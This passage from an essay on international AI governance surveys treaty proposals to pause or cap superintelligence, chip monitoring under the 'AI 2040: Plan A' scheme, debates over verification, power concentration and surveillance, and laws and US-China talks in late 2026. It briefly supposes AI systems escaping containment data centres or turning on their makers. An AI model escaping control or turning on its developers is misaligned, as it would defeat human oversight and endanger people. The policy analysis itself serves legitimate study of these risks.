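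They would keep the halt until alignment research had a record of success over many years, which could take decades. They concede that governments might have to choose between letting a secret project finish first and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Those governments would then be in the same position as the careful leader with a reckless rival, but later and with better safety research. They also accept that no government is yet willing to sign such a treaty, and suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures.

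### Who may see the evidence?

Inspectors can enforce a permanent ban without knowing how to make AI safe. If an agreement allows stronger systems once they are safe, somebody has to decide when they are safe, and Carlsmith thinks that decision is much harder to make between countries than within one.

An American company can show its methods to an American regulator and expect them to stay secret. But an international body would include Chinese staff, or people secretly working for China, so the United States would assume that anything it submitted would reach the Chinese government immediately. Such leaks would speed up secret projects, so a more thorough safety review would reduce how long the agreement could hold those projects off.

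Countries could avoid the problem by sharing all their research, but the leader would give up its advantage in methods and might regret it if the agreement collapsed. They could also refuse to approve any new systems, but Carlsmith considers that a serious flaw because the pause is meant to make progress on safety and eventually use it. He mentions AI evaluators and more neutral third parties as possible compromises, but nobody has shown that rivals would trust them.

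### The plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes year by year what might happen if the United States made good decisions and other countries followed their own interests. It proposes sharing almost everything. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, explains how a deal could work without trust. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. The planners think they could find 98.5% of the existing chips. All the chips would go into registered data centres that both countries could inspect. The monitoring devices would need another year or two of development. Rodriguez and Cox report that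 the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The two countries then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts, and use them to work on alignment in data centres built to keep them from escaping. Each government supervises its own companies and lets the others watch, without a global regulator. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the data centres built under it, so that nobody could resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before.

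Unlike Scher and colleagues, the planners are afraid of going too slowly, for three reasons. First, arms agreements tend to collapse. Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Second, better chips and methods would make monitoring harder each year. Third, inspectors would miss 1.5% of chips, and a secret project using them could start an intelligence explosion, though the planners calculate that it would need more than a decade.

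The earlier catch-up formula gives a reason to treat that figure with caution. If methods improved threefold each year, a project with 1.5% of the computing power would need just under four years to train a system as strong as the open projects could have trained at the start. An intelligence explosion may require a much stronger system than that. A small project would also have few chips for experiments, though under this plan it could read everyone else's research.

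The plan's critics are more doubtful about the politics than the technology. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how the two countries could watch and destroy each other's chips, but includes no procedures for making joint decisions. They would need such procedures because they would have to agree every time they raised the ceiling.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Those terms would give China access to American methods and time to catch up. If the United States kept a decisive lead, China would see the agreement as a way to hold China down. Alexander makes much the same observation about China's incentives but finds it encouraging, because a losing country should welcome an enforced tie. This reasoning does not explain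 why the United States, as the leader, would sign.

Kokotajlo answers that the leader is in danger too. Nuclear weapons rarely threaten the country that owns them, but he thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on their makers. He also says that a president couldn't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but could use superintelligence that way. He points to the Second World War as a precedent for cooperation without trust, because American and Soviet officials planned together while Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project.

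Semafor reports that people who want faster AI object on more basic grounds, dismissing the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Like the sceptical rivals discussed earlier, they see no benefit in a slowdown.

The planners estimate a 5% to 20% chance that this plan or something like it happens. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe.

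### Power, rivals and surveillance

Carlsmith worries most that collective restraint may concentrate power. A national regulator can approve AI systems without controlling any itself, but no equally neutral body exists between states. Countries may therefore merge their efforts into one project, or let the strongest government enforce the rules. An organisation able to overrule the United States and China on AI would be stronger than any existing international body, and a future leader might misuse it.

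Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestrained race would concentrate power even more than a treaty would. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, they think between one and ten people might control it, with little public oversight. They suggest limiting the treaty's powers to a narrow purpose and dividing control among several countries. Carlsmith adds that an agreement could expire unless members renewed it. The comparison with a race is a good reply to people who would let the race continue, but a weaker one to those who would accept national licensing without a global authority.

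Another objection is that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. A perfect freeze would preserve each country's relative position, but a democracy might obey rules that its rival broke, or reveal its methods during safety reviews. Carlsmith criticises some AI safety advocates for dismissing this danger, since a permanent dictatorship would also be a disaster. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their treaty, but consider it smaller than the risk of extinction.

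Their argument is strongest if superintelligence is very hard to control, for the reason given in Tegmark's dispute. A government that expects to keep control of its AI has more to lose by sharing its lead. The Chinese government would also be less tempted to cheat if it feared losing control, but other governments can't check whether it does.

Surveillance is the hardest drawback to avoid. A government can count chips without watching many people, but to be confident that nobody is doing forbidden research, it has to know what researchers are working on. Carlsmith finds the methods needed to be nearly certain of this frightening in themselves, even with AI to protect people's privacy. Scher and colleagues would restrict a fairly small profession, partly so that governments never need to monitor everyone's computers. They point out that governments already restrict nuclear research and inspect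 nuclear sites.

Plan A would extend the monitoring further. AI would make economies grow so fast that differences in growth could upset the balance of power. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would increase about ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones under heavy monitoring. The agreement would then cover much of the economy, and its inspectors would have considerable power over ordinary life.

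### Laws and talks in late 2026

The laws and agreements reached by autumn 2026 were much weaker than any of these proposals. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. From August 2026, it lets the European Commission fine makers of general-purpose models and have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. A company could still train such a model elsewhere and use it for its own research.

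The EU has since postponed some other parts of the law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that duties for high-risk uses of AI moved to December 2027 and August 2028. New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026.

New York's RAISE Act for frontier models takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to register from November (WXXI News, 2026, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*). Registration is a useful first step because the state learns who the developers are, but it is much weaker than requiring a licence to train.

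The federal government relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Courts can't enforce the accord, so a company that found its auditor too strict could leave. Earlier that month, OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

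The United States and China had also started to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). An incident channel could reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, and could be an early step towards the confidence-building that Scher and colleagues propose. But the September announcement set no limit on capabilities and gave neither country the right to inspect the other's chips.
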